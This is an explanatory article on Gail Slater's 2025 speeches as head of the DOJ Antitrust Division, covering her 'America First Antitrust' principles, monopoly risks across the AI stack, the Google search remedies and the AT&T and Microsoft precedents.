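# Gail Slater's speeches on competition in artificial intelligence markets

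## Who is Gail Slater, and what did she mean by "America First Antitrust"?

Abigail "Gail" Slater is an Irish-born American lawyer who headed the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, which enforces federal competition law, from March 2025 to February 2026. In speeches during 2025, she argued that the United States would lead in artificial intelligence by keeping its markets open to new firms. She thought antitrust cases would do more to keep them open than regulating AI or shielding the largest companies. She called her policy "America First Antitrust" and used conservative arguments to defend strict enforcement to a Republican Party that had mostly doubted it since the 1980s. She left office after the White House asked her to resign, as Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Antitrust Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States* (2026).

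### The law and the agencies

Most US antitrust law rests on two statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact between competitors to fix prices, and it forbids monopolization. Being a monopoly is legal, but a firm breaks the law when it wins or keeps a monopoly through exclusionary conduct, which means shutting rivals out by something other than a better product or a lower price. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government sue to stop a merger that is likely to lessen competition, before any harm has occurred.

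The Division needs a court order to split up a company. If it wins its case, the court orders a remedy to restore competition. The remedy can be structural, which splits the firm, or behavioral, which governs its conduct. Many cases end sooner in a consent decree, which is a settlement that the court enters as a binding order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate agency led by several commissioners, shares antitrust enforcement with the Division. The FTC can write rules, which the Division cannot do, but only the Division can bring criminal charges. Slater told law students in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks to the Ohio State University* that companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify both agencies, so that they can investigate and, if necessary, sue before the deal closes. The agencies then decide between themselves which will review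 the merger. They had divided the technology giants in the same way, with the Division suing Google and Apple while the FTC sued Meta.

### Slater's route to the job

Slater worked as an FTC lawyer from 2004 to 2014 and then for the Internet Association, a lobby group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon. She handled technology policy in the first Trump White House and held senior posts at Fox and the streaming company Roku. She then advised JD Vance, who was a senator at the time.

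Her decade at the FTC seems to have influenced her views most. In *Agriculture, Antitrust, and Chesterton's Fence*, a speech at Drake University in Iowa in November 2025, Slater counted herself among the enforcers who had let parts of the economy grow concentrated. She recalled the accepted wisdom that markets correct themselves, that concentration rarely matters, and that exclusionary conduct is rare and short-lived. The Google search case led many conservatives to question those assumptions. The Justice Department filed it in 2020, during Trump's first term, and Slater said it was the Antitrust Division's first monopolization case in 20 years.

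Slater came to the job without a declared position on AI. When Senator Josh Hawley asked at her confirmation hearing in February 2025 whether AI was concentrating power, she "didn't want to make a call yet", Axios reported. The Senate confirmed her in March by 78 votes to 19.

### The Notre Dame speech

Slater set out her policy on April 28, 2025, at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana, in a speech titled *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*. She began with the Studebaker car factory in nearby South Bend, which closed in 1963, and the long decline that followed. She blamed policy as well as markets, saying that free-trade agreements, mass migration and weak antitrust enforcement had brought growth that passed many towns by, and that cheap goods did not make up for it. She said people also need to be able to start a business or find a better employer, which they can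 do only where firms compete. She promised to stand up for "forgotten" consumers, workers and small businesses, including "Little Tech", a label for start-ups and smaller technology firms.

The speech rests on three principles: liberty, fidelity to the law as written, and distrust of regulation.

On liberty, Slater traced American hostility to monopoly back to the Boston Tea Party, a protest against the East India Company's monopoly as well as a tax. Monopolies then needed a grant from the king, but in the nineteenth century they arose without one in oil and railroads. In 1873, Granger movement farmers denounced the railways' "absolute tyranny". Senator John Sherman likewise argued in 1890 that a people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the necessities of life. A conservative who fears coercion by the state therefore has the same reason to fear it from a company.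 Slater took her names for the two dangers, "Tyranny.gov" and "Tyranny.com", from the journalist Sohrab Ahmari.

She thought online platforms held a kind of power that railroads and oil trusts had lacked. Like those monopolies, platforms can control prices and exclude competitors, but they also control much of the country's communication, and with it which news people see and, she said, how candidates win or lose elections. At her hearing she warned that someone could be "disappeared from the internet" when only two platforms supply the news. Later, at Drake, she pointed to 2021, when banks and platforms dropped many conservatives.

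This argument has a gap, because no antitrust statute forbids a company from taking down a post. Slater had already partly addressed it in *Questions for the Record* (2025), her written answers to senators. Antitrust law uses a consumer welfare standard, a test of whether conduct harms consumers. Enforcers have often looked mainly at prices, but Slater read the standard more broadly. She wrote that even when a service is free, competition protects consumers on matters other than price, such as privacy, the moderation or censorship of users' speech, and addictive algorithms. In support, she cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that lists quality, service and safety alongside cost. On this reading, heavy-handed moderation is a form of poor quality, which a firm can get away with more easily when its users have nowhere else to go.

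That is a respectable reading of the law, and it also applies to AI products, many of which are free. But it only helps if competitors behave differently. If rival platforms all moderate the same way, ending a monopoly does little for people whose posts they remove.

Slater's principle of fidelity to the law holds that agencies should enforce the laws Congress passed, "not the laws they wish Congress had passed", and should read phrases such as "restraint of trade" as lawyers understood them in 1890. She drew two conclusions from it, and both favor the enforcer. The first is that the law protects workers, since the old phrase covered restraints on working at a trade. As an example, she cited a Nevada jury that had convicted a man that same month of conspiring for three years to hold down the wages of home health nurses. The second is that new economic theory cannot turn old precedents into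 "a dead letter", because only the Supreme Court can do that. The Court has never overruled its merger decisions of the 1960s, which were far stricter than later practice, so a government lawyer who accepts Slater's argument has more grounds to sue over a merger.

The distrust of regulation follows from the other two. Slater argued that concentrated markets invite regulation, so a government that keeps markets competitive will need less of it. She quoted Robert Jackson, a predecessor from the 1930s, who called antitrust "the lowest degree of government control that business can expect". Her main example was the 2008 financial crisis, after which the government imposed heavy new rules on banks that had grown "too big to fail". She asked whether stronger antitrust enforcement could have spared the country those rules. It probably would have made little or no difference, because agencies reviewing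 bank mergers looked mainly at competition for deposits in local markets, which would seldom have stopped a bank from growing nationwide.

Slater had a stronger basis for citing the economist George Stigler, who showed how an industry can capture its regulators and use their rules to keep newcomers out. She had set up an Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force to find such rules. She preferred antitrust to regulation, comparing the first to a scalpel and the second to a sledgehammer.

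She mentioned AI only once in the speech, in a passing reference to deregulation that would "unleash innovation in AI and other technologies", with a footnote to Trump's executive order on the subject. But the speech contains the two ideas on which she later based her case about AI, that private gatekeepers can stifle newcomers and that rules can do the same when only established companies can afford to follow them.

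### How critics and allies took it

Surprisingly, the warmest reception came from the anti-monopoly movement that had supported President Biden's enforcers. In *Open Markets Responds to AAG Gail Slater’s Speech*, Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, welcomed Slater's promise to protect liberty against corporate as well as government power. He credited five years of bipartisan cooperation for the court victories against Google. But he wrote that he could have no faith in the administration's antitrust agenda until it reversed Trump's recent firing of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, which he considered illegal.

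Whether a president may fire a commissioner without cause was an awkward question for a policy justified by a professed fear of Tyranny.gov. Slater had avoided it in her written answers, telling Senator Adam Schiff that she had not had occasion to consider it.

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, read the speech as a sign that aggressive enforcement would continue, especially against digital platforms and in markets that affect household budgets. In *Justice Department Introduces ‘America First Antitrust’ Policy* (2025), Abbott also expected the agencies to feel free to rely on older precedents. But he thought the campaign against anticompetitive regulations was most significant. It could go far beyond the reforms of earlier administrations, and he hoped it would bring major economic benefits. Free-market readers could therefore find something to like if they gave more weight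 to the deregulation than to the lawsuits.

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a free-market think tank, applauded what Slater had said about statutes and regulation. But in *The Big Things Gail Slater Omitted in Her Notre Dame Speech*, he complained that she had mourned a car factory without showing what harm technology companies had done. He wrote that Google accounted for $6.3 billion of economic activity in Indiana in 2024, and that more than 368,000 businesses there used its free tools. He also argued that search kept improving and that AI was fast becoming an alternative to it. He wanted her to settle the Google cases and move on.

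The Indiana figures do not rebut the charge against Google, because a monopolist can be very useful to its customers and still have shut out rivals who would have served them better. A federal court had already ruled in 2024 that Google broke the law in search. The point about AI is harder to dismiss, because the case for a drastic remedy weakens if chatbots can take users from Google without a court's help. Slater had addressed this a week before her Notre Dame speech, outside the courthouse where the hearing on search remedies was about to open. She said in *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments* that Google would extend its control to AI unless the court stopped it. Steidler's own list of rivals gives her some support, since three of the five products on it belonged to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

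Other critics told Slater to listen more closely to economists. She pointed out at Drake that the Division employed 50 economists with doctorates and worked with them on every case. But she would not let their models override binding precedent.

### How much was new?

Slater's "America First Antitrust" differs less from the previous administration's approach than the name suggests. The law firm Steptoe compared her principles with the record of Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under Biden and was a hero to progressives, and found a close match for most of them. Kanter had told senators in 2021 that competitive harm goes beyond price and may include damage to the "marketplace of ideas". In 2023 he said of his staff, "I don't view us as regulators. We're law enforcers." Slater kept the merger guidelines that he and the FTC issued that year, which relied on the same old precedents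 as her approach. The Division's interest in AI also predated her. Under Kanter, it held a workshop on the subject at Stanford, where he gave the opening speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks at the Promoting Competition*.

Slater was open about continuing some of her predecessors' priorities. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what she would keep from Kanter and from Makan Delrahim, who held the post in Trump's first term, she listed protection for workers, concern about dominant firms buying young rivals, and the "critical need" to prevent monopolies in digital markets. She also told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that she would make enforcement against Big Tech a priority.

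The main change was in mergers. Kanter had disliked settling merger cases, but Slater said she would settle when the companies offered an effective structural remedy, usually the sale of the part of the business that caused the problem. She told an audience in Washington that she would not accept "bullshit consent decrees", the trade news site PYMNTS reported in *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025). Harmless mergers would go through faster. "We'll just get out of the way", she told Ahmari (2025) in an interview for the magazine *UnHerd*.

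America First Antitrust was mostly Kanter's policy on monopolies combined with a more lenient policy on mergers and a push for deregulation. The conservative argument for it was newer, and it mattered politically because it gave Republicans their own reasons to support cases that progressives had championed.

No speech of hers on AI is known from the months after September 2025; at Drake, in November, she spoke about farming. Her 2025 remarks that matter for AI are these:

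- **April 2, Little Tech Competition Summit, Washington.** Slater rejected the claim that large technology companies are too important to national security for antitrust enforcement, PYMNTS reported.
- **April 21, federal courthouse, Washington.** Slater said that nothing would advance AI faster than an open and competitive market.
- **April 28, Notre Dame Law School.** Slater laid out the principles of America First Antitrust.
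- **September 16, Georgetown University.** In *Unleashing Innovation the American Way* (2025), Slater used the history of AT&T and Microsoft to argue that remedies against monopolists make room for new technologies, AI among them.
- **September 18, Fordham University, New York.** In *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, her fullest treatment of AI, Slater described what firms need in order to build competitive AI and how a dominant company might keep it from them.

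## Where in the AI industry did she see a danger of monopoly?

In her Fordham speech of September 2025, Slater saw a danger of monopoly in the supplies and sales channels that every AI firm needs. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to law firms, for example, needs chips and data centers to run it and a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve as the base for many products. It also needs a way to reach customers, such as an app store or a place on a phone's home screen. The industry calls this supply chain the AI stack, and Slater divided it into infrastructure, foundation models and the applications that people use.

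A firm that controls one layer while competing in another can use the first against its rivals by refusing to supply them, charging them more, or giving its own product the best place on a device. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two examples. Microsoft raised the price of access to its Bing search service shortly after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a search company that relied on that access, was about to launch its own AI product. Google made its Gemini model the default assistant on its Pixel phones. Such acts are not necessarily illegal. Slater did not accuse any company of monopolizing AI, and said only that exclusionary behavior of this kind was a legitimate subject of antitrust inquiry.

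In the speech, Slater developed her points about data and models but mentioned chips and computing power only as "the infrastructure layer". This is odd because, as Corrigan points out, computing is usually the most expensive part of building an AI system. She may have concentrated on data because the Division had just won a ruling about it against Google.

### Data

Her argument begins with a loop she called a flywheel. When people use a search engine, their clicks show which results were useful. The engine improves, attracts more people and collects more clicks, while a rival with few users improves slowly and stays small. Slater expected this loop to matter even more in AI, because models need large amounts of good data and because AI makes data valuable in businesses that never thought of themselves as data businesses, such as farming.

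The supply of public data is also finite. As developers use it up, Slater reasoned, the data that companies hold privately will gain value, and firms may merge to get it. A firm might also buy a company to keep its data from rivals. She singled out health care, where there is already some sign of this. Corrigan notes that Google is building AI health tools with data from Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers that it bought, and Amazon is doing the same with data from One Medical, a clinic chain that it bought.

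This part of her argument probably has the most legal force in merger cases. The government can challenge a merger under the Clayton Act without proving that anyone has a monopoly, and the merger guidelines that Slater kept from the Biden years already mention deals that deny data to rivals.

She also warned that a monopolist may cite its users' privacy as a pretext for refusing to share data or to let other products work with its own. The privacy concern can be real, since search records reveal people's illnesses and debts. But a monopolist has a weaker case for refusing if safeguards would meet the concern. The Google judgment, for example, requires companies that receive search data to meet security standards and accept regular privacy audits.

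It is uncertain how well the flywheel argument carries over from search to AI. Corrigan thinks a similar loop could protect the largest AI developers, but he also mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its R1 model partly on synthetic data (data that other models generate). If that works widely, private stores of data will matter less than Slater expected. Her comparison of data to oil is also a little misleading, because only one person can burn a barrel of oil, while many firms can use the same data at once. A court can therefore order a company to share its data without depriving the company of it.

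### Open models and political bias

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run the model. The developer of a closed model sells access to it, and can raise the price, change the terms or cut off a customer that has become a competitor. A start-up that builds on an open model avoids this risk and the huge cost of training a foundation model from scratch. Slater therefore said open models remove a significant barrier for Little Tech. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had made much the same argument.

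She added the condition that a truly open model must not be "unilaterally maintained by a single vendor" that imposes restrictions on its users. Corrigan explains that one reason to worry about this is that a dominant company may give a model away so that outside developers build products that fit its other services. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta opened its Llama models for this reason.

Taken literally, Slater's condition would disqualify most leading open-weight models, because a single company develops each of them. But a company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. It still controls the license and the next version, which matter a great deal to a start-up that must keep up with the best systems.

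The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. A start-up that accepts a slightly less capable model can therefore avoid depending on the large American developers. This is good for competition but awkward for Slater, who wanted open markets because they would keep America ahead. Corrigan argued in May 2025 that a more varied American industry might have produced a competitor like DeepSeek.

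Slater also thought competition between models protects against ideological bias. A slant in one foundation model can carry over into every product that uses it, and she thought AI might concentrate control over speech even more than today's platforms do. She wanted people to be able to choose among rival models with different approaches. The Division had told a court in July 2025 that antitrust law can protect competition between viewpoints in news markets, and she extended the idea to AI.

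She was right that a bias in a foundation model spreads further than a bias in one app. Whether competition fixes this depends on how different the competitors are. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same blind spots. Even ten companies may well end up with similar biases if they train on much the same public text.

### The Google Search case

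Slater's main example was the Google Search case, in which Google's control of distribution had led to control of data. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. It had paid billions of dollars to companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to be the default search engine on their products. Because of these contracts, half of all searches went exclusively to Google, and rivals lost the data they needed to improve.

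The contracts also helped to pay for themselves. With no serious rival, Google could raise the price of search ads, and it often kept each increase to between 5% and 15% so that advertisers would mistake it for an ordinary fluctuation. It then spent some of the profit on the next round of contracts.

AI barely figured in the 2023 trial, when no witness described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in April 2025, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions that they would once have typed into Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of AI. Google argued that the court should do little because the chatbot market was already competitive, but the Antitrust Division wanted the court to act before Google could extend its dominance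 to AI.

The Division and the states sought broad remedies against Google. The Justice Department at first also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but before the hearing it dropped that demand and asked instead for advance notice of certain acquisitions and investments. Judge Mehta announced his decision on September 2, 2025, in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

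| What the government asked for | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sale of the Android operating system if other remedies failed | Refused |
| A ban on nearly all payments for default placement | Refused, but the contracts cannot be exclusive or tie up a default for more than a year |
| Sharing of search and advertising data with competitors | Ordered for some search data, refused for advertising data |
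| Licensing of search results and search ads to competitors | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens on which users choose a search engine | Refused |
| Advance notice of certain acquisitions and investments | Refused |
| A right for publishers to keep their content out of Google's AI training | Refused |

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome partly because Google had not used the browser to impose the illegal contracts. He also found that Google's success owed a lot to lawful causes such as the quality of its search engine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), and the law requires stronger proof of causation before a court splits up a company. He feared that banning Google's payments would badly hurt phone makers, wireless carriers and small browser companies that rely on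 them for part of their income. He saw no connection between the illegal contracts and Google's investments.

Slater could still point to important gains for AI companies. The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app as well as search. When the parties argued over the details, Google said it had no market power in AI and wanted to remain free to license Google Maps or YouTube to phone makers on the condition that they also distribute Gemini. Mehta rejected this request on December 5, 2025, in a second opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), because it would let Google repeat in AI the kind of conduct that had been illegal in search. The court thus protected a market that Google did not yet dominate, as Slater had wanted.

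The data sharing works differently. Suppose that OpenAI wants to improve the way ChatGPT answers questions about recent events. The chatbot has to find current web pages before it answers, so it needs a search index, which is a database of pages, and a good way to rank them. OpenAI would go through these steps:

1. **Certification.** OpenAI applies to become a "qualified competitor". It has to show the government, which takes advice from a technical committee of experts, that it plans to invest and compete in search or against it. It must also keep the data secure and pose no risk to national security. Mehta widened the definition so that AI companies could qualify, and they must renew their status every year.
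2. **Data.** Google gives OpenAI some of the data in its search index, which can help OpenAI to fill gaps in its own. Google also shares records of which links people clicked and how long they hovered over them, and OpenAI can use these to learn which pages are most useful.
3. **Borrowed results.** While OpenAI builds up its own search technology, it can license results from Google for five years. In the first year it can use them for at most 40% of its queries.

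This would help a company that has users and money but lacks Google's years of search data. It would do much less for a start-up that cannot afford computing power or cannot reach users with its app.

### Appeals and delays

Eight months after Mehta's decision, no competitor had received any data. Google had appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing, as Berg (2026) reported in *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*. In May, Mehta denied the request for the time being because the sharing was still months away and could not yet harm Google, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

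The parties were still arguing over procedure that month. Google wanted automatic access, for its outside lawyers only, to the business plans that companies submit when they apply for certification. Some states wanted to keep the plans from Google entirely unless a judge ordered otherwise. In an order in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2026), Mehta chose the Justice Department's compromise, which lets Google see the material the technical committee relied on only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the material to decide whether to object. These precautions are reasonable, but the order lasts only six years, and AI companies release new models every few months.

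The government has also appealed, filing its notice in February 2026, the month Slater left. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the ruling as imposing "only modest limits" on Google's contracts. The appeal mainly targets Google's payments to be the default search engine. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

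The states have a good point. A one-year contract gives Apple a regular chance to switch, but Google can still outbid a smaller rival every year. Vaheesan (2026) goes further in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complaining that judges in both the search case and the separate advertising technology case found that Google had broken the law, yet left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

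### How concentrated is AI?

The search case shows that Google had the means to carry its power into AI, but not that AI markets are closed. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025), his April 2025 testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee, he said that competition was strong at every layer of the AI stack and that regulation was the real threat to it. He cited a map of the industry that listed 2,011 companies in 2024, 578 of them new, and said that 11 developers had built models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024.

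The number of developers with advanced models is much better evidence of competition than the number of AI companies, since a thousand start-ups can all depend on the same few suppliers. The number of such developers counts against any claim that one firm controlled foundation models.

Chilson and Corrigan drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same figures on cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power instead of buying it. Corrigan, using shares published in February 2024, put Amazon at 31% of the world market, Microsoft at 24% and Google at 11%. He called the market highly concentrated because three companies held two-thirds of it. Chilson called it healthy, pointing out that the leader had only about 30% and had lost a few percentage points.

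Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether three large companies are enough for competition. They might be if customers could switch easily between them, but Corrigan gives reasons to doubt that they can. Cloud systems do not work with one another, so a start-up that switches has to adapt its software and retrain its staff, and some providers charge a fee for taking data out. Chilson's evidence of shifting market shares does not settle the question, because Microsoft and Google gained part of the share that Amazon lost.

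Cloud providers can also gain influence over a start-up by investing in it. Corrigan cites the January 2023 deal in which Microsoft put $10 billion of cash and computing credits into OpenAI. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider and got 75% of its profits until it recovered its investment. Slater did not discuss such partnerships at Fordham, though Biden's enforcers had scrutinized them, as Jody Godoy of Reuters noted in her report on the speech.

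Corrigan took the deal as proof that OpenAI's triumph over the technology giants had been "short-lived". That judgment now looks premature. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and two of the three began as start-ups. Their success supports Chilson's view of the model layer, but it took very large sums of money, and a newcomer would need similar backing.

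Chips are probably the most concentrated part of the AI stack. Corrigan left them out of his study, but even Chilson spoke of Nvidia's "dominance" in the graphics processors that train and run most AI models. He thought Nvidia led because it was first and most innovative, and that AMD, Google, Amazon and Chinese companies were spending billions to catch up. If he is right, Nvidia's position is lawful, though an enforcer would still want to know if Nvidia uses it to keep customers from buying rival chips. Slater's reasoning about key inputs applies to chips and cloud computing at least as well as to data, but she did not pursue it there.

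## Why did she prefer antitrust to regulation and to national champions?

Slater argued against two alternatives to antitrust because she thought either would help today's leading AI firms stay on top. One was for the government to write rules for AI companies. The other was for it to protect the largest of them, on the grounds that the country needs them in its contest with China.

### The scalpel and the sledgehammer

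Slater objected to regulation first because of its timing. At Fordham, she said that rules written in an industry's early years limit the direction of innovation for every firm in it. Lawyers call such rules ex ante because they apply before anyone has done harm. An antitrust case is ex post, because it comes after a company has broken the law, and it binds only that company. Slater had said earlier, at Notre Dame, that the company's obligations last only as long as it takes to restore competition, while a regulation covers a whole industry "for time immemorial". She called antitrust a scalpel and regulation a sledgehammer because of these differences.

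She also thought that regulation favors large companies. If the law requires every AI developer to hire auditors, a giant company will hardly notice the cost, but a start-up may have to hire fewer engineers to pay for them. Incumbents therefore have a reason to lobby for rules. Slater cited a February 2025 speech in Paris in which Vance, by then vice president, said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those already ahead in the market. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was also suspicious when AI companies asked for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

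This is a good argument against rules that treat all firms alike, but legislators can also write rules for large firms only. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts "gatekeeper" platforms, so a start-up has no compliance costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *Big tech* that Slater lobbied for a similar bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, while she was at Roku. The bill, which never passed, would have barred the largest technology companies from favoring their own products. A lobbyist speaks for her employer, so this does not prove that Slater changed her mind. But her choice between a scalpel and a sledgehammer leaves out rules that apply in advance only to dominant firms.

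### The national champion defense

A national champion is a company that a government favors or shields in the belief that the country's strength depends on it. At the Little Tech Competition Summit in April 2025, Slater said that some technology companies were presenting themselves as "de facto, quasi national champions" in the AI race, PYMNTS reported. These companies argued that they were too important to national security for the government to enforce antitrust law against them now. She replied that the law contains no such defense, and that the companies came close to asking for "a de facto exemption".

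She was right about the law, but an administration can decide not to sue, so the companies need to persuade only the officials who make that decision, not a judge.

Before Slater was confirmed, CEI had presented the opposing view. It asked senators to consider whether more antitrust scrutiny would hold America back against China, and pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were expected to invest in AI. It also cited a 2011 article in which Slater had called Google's project to scan millions of books "hugely ambitious – perhaps even arrogant", and wondered how she would view similarly ambitious AI projects.

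Antitrust law does not forbid a company to be large or to invest heavily, so most of this spending was never at risk. But a remedy can reduce the profits that pay for research, which would harm the country if the company were its best hope in an important technology. Slater responded to this concern in her Georgetown speech that September. She said, "National champions are too often national chokepoints", and described three past cases in which a remedy against a dominant company had helped new industries to grow.

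### The patents AT&T had to share

In 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T, the telephone monopoly, for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's operating companies, which ran the telephone service, bought their equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer AT&T also owned. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies, but under a 1956 settlement AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

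The patents came mostly from Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, which had invented the transistor. Slater credited the decree with the rapid growth of Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Intel, and so with the beginnings of Silicon Valley. She concluded that enforcers do not need to predict what inventors will do with a technology, as long as they stop a monopolist from hoarding it. She cited Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, who said the antitrust case had allowed the commercial chip industry "to really get started". But Moore was referring to the 1949 lawsuit and Bell Labs' liberal licensing as well as the 1956 decree.

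Slater also cited the main study of the decree, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues matched Bell's patents with similar patents owned by other companies and compared how often later patents cited each group, since a citation is a sign that a new invention builds on an old one. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

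In an earlier version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) reported that the decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and that 58% of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications. They estimated that other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more over the next five years than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% for large, old companies. This fits Slater's view that dominant firms' control of key technologies hurts Little Tech most.

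Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations in telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit. Competitors could now use Bell's patents but had few customers, because AT&T still owned the operating companies, which refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. The researchers concluded that sharing technology is not enough when the monopolist still controls access to buyers. The Google search remedies may have the same weakness, since they give competitors data but let Google keep paying for default placement.

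Slater did not mention why the government gave up on breaking up AT&T in 1956. The Defense Department had lobbied hard against a breakup because it considered the company vital to national defense. In one of her three success stories, then, the government accepted the national champion argument. The outcome still supports her position, because AT&T stayed whole and still had 82% of the equipment market in the 1970s.

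### The breakup of AT&T

Slater's favorite example was Thomas Carter, a rancher who wanted to take phone calls while out on his land. In 1959, he introduced the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone, and AT&T fought to keep it off its network. Slater wondered how many other inventors had never tried. But as she acknowledged, Carter won partly because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled in his favor. His story therefore also shows that a regulator can open a market.

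The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. The company argued that a breakup would weaken the country in the Cold War, and the Defense Department again pressed for a settlement. This time William Baxter, who headed the Antitrust Division under President Reagan, refused to back down. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone business, which became seven independent regional companies in January 1984. They had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment.

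Slater concluded from the AT&T case that a monopolist in one market can hold back inventors in neighboring markets. She thought competition among the phone companies created by the breakup let Steve Jobs sell the iPhone without the obstacles that the inventor Thomas Carter had faced. She also took the case as proof that the national champion argument was "fearmongering", since America broke up AT&T and still won the Cold War.

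*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) provides better evidence than either of these points. Slater cited it for AT&T's market shares and for Bell Labs' continued innovation, but she left out its main finding. The paper compares technical fields in which Bell had often patented with closely related fields in which it had not. American inventors' patenting followed the same trend in both until 1982, when AT&T agreed to the breakup. From then until 1990, patenting in Bell's fields was 19% higher than the comparison predicted, or 1,065 extra patents a year. The margin of error is wide, from 7% to 31%.

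Companies with earlier patents accounted for 63% of the increase, so the breakup seems to have helped capable firms that AT&T had kept out even more than it helped newcomers.

Research on the Bell breakup also partly answers CEI's worry about weakening a leading company. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated what would have happened without the breakup by building a "synthetic" Bell from the patent records of companies such as IBM, Kodak and General Electric. Bell's actual successors filed 24% fewer patents than this comparison predicted but about 16 more a year that were highly cited, so Bell Labs apparently shifted from minor work to more important work.

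Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but research spending in the industry also rose, from about 4% of sales to 6%. The same researchers found that patenting in oil-related fields rose by a similar amount, about 15%, after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. They left open whether the AT&T case is a model for today. That depends on whether a company controls a bottleneck as important as the local telephone line, and whether other firms are ready to enter once it opens. In AI, the nearest equivalents are probably chips and cloud computing, which Slater discussed least.

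What happened after the breakup fits less well with a policy called "America First". The regional companies could now buy equipment from anyone, including foreign manufacturers. America went from a $1.1 billion surplus in telecommunications equipment trade in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, though the breakup may have caused only part of that change. Slater spoke as if competition would bring both more innovation in America and leadership by American companies, but the first can happen without the second.

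### The Microsoft decree

The evidence is weakest for Slater's most recent example, the Microsoft case. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in 1998 for using its Windows monopoly to dictate which programs ran on personal computers and how. A judge ordered a breakup, but an appeals court threw out that order while agreeing that Microsoft had broken the law. The Bush administration then settled. The 2002 decree required Microsoft to disclose the interfaces that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows, and barred it from favoring its own products in ways that cut competitors off from customers.

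Slater used the Microsoft case to explain "leapfrog competition", in which a newcomer beats a monopolist by making its product less important, as the web and the smartphone did to Windows. She argued that such newcomers need protection while they are small, when a monopolist can still stop them. Without the decree, she said, Microsoft might have kept iTunes from working with Apple's devices and could have stifled the young Google.

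Google and Apple grew quickly after 2002, but it is less clear whether they needed the decree to do so. Apple is the better example of a company that did, because iTunes for Windows depended on Microsoft's cooperation and let Apple sell iPods to people who did not own a Mac. Google was a website and needed much less from Windows, although Microsoft could have used Internet Explorer to steer people to its own search engine.

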